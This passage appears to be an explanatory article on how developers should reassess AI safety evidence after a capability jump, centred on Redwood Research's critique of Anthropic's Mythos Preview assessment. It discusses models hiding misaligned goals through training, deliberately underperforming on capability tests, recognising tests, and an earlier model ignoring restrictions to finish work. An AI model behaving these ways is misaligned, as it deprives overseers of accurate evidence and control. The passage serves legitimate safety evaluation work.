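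Redwood Research adds that a model may need strong covert abilities for misaligned goals to survive training. Suppose 90 of 100 misaligned models hide their goals badly and 10 hide them well. If training corrects 95% of the bad hiders and 20% of the good ones, an average of 4.5 bad hiders and 8 good ones remain. Good hiders now make up 64% of the remaining models, up from 10%. Knowing that most models are poor at hiding their goals is therefore less reassuring than it seems. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview's own covert abilities, which answers much of this objection unless the model underperformed on purpose.

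Redwood Research accepts that, even without evidence from the assessments, models at the level of Mythos Preview seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It mainly disputes the reasons for believing this. If the confidence comes mostly from prior expectations and the tests add little, each large jump in capability leaves the developer with less reason to call its next model safe. Redwood Research made a similar criticism in November, arguing that Google DeepMind's safety reports on the Gemini 4 models did not demonstrate a low risk of losing control.

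Continuity with earlier models is a good reason to begin with a low estimate of risk, particularly if the training process has changed little. But the new model still needs its own tests, because some of the old conclusions depended on the earlier models' level of ability, which it may have surpassed.

### Which conclusions to redo, discount or keep

After a large jump in capability, a developer should first recheck every conclusion that depended on what the older model couldn't do. It should measure covert abilities again, test whether its monitoring and security can contain the new model, and recalculate the harm that one successful attempt could cause. It should also review the model's access, because permissions that were safe for an unreliable assistant may not be safe for a skilled one. The developer should do this before using the model widely inside the company. Anthropic admits that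 it didn't know how much risk Mythos Preview posed when it first deployed the model internally.

The developer should give less weight to favourable evidence from weaker models, including their good records in use and experiments on how misalignment arises. This evidence should count for less the wider the capability gap is or the more the training has changed. The developer should also give less weight to clean results on tests that the new model can recognise as tests, and to low capability scores that nobody has checked with additional training.

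Some conclusions do not need to change. If a review found that a set of training tasks did not reward seeking power, that finding still applies to those tasks, though the developer must review any new ones. Records of how older models behaved remain accurate and provide a baseline for the new model.

Evidence that an older model behaved badly should usually carry over to its successor better than evidence that it behaved well. If the older model ignored restrictions to finish its work, the developer should assume that a successor trained in a similar way may do so too, until held-out tests and closely supervised use show otherwise. A higher capability score is no reason to think the fault has gone, and greater capability may make each remaining instance more harmful.
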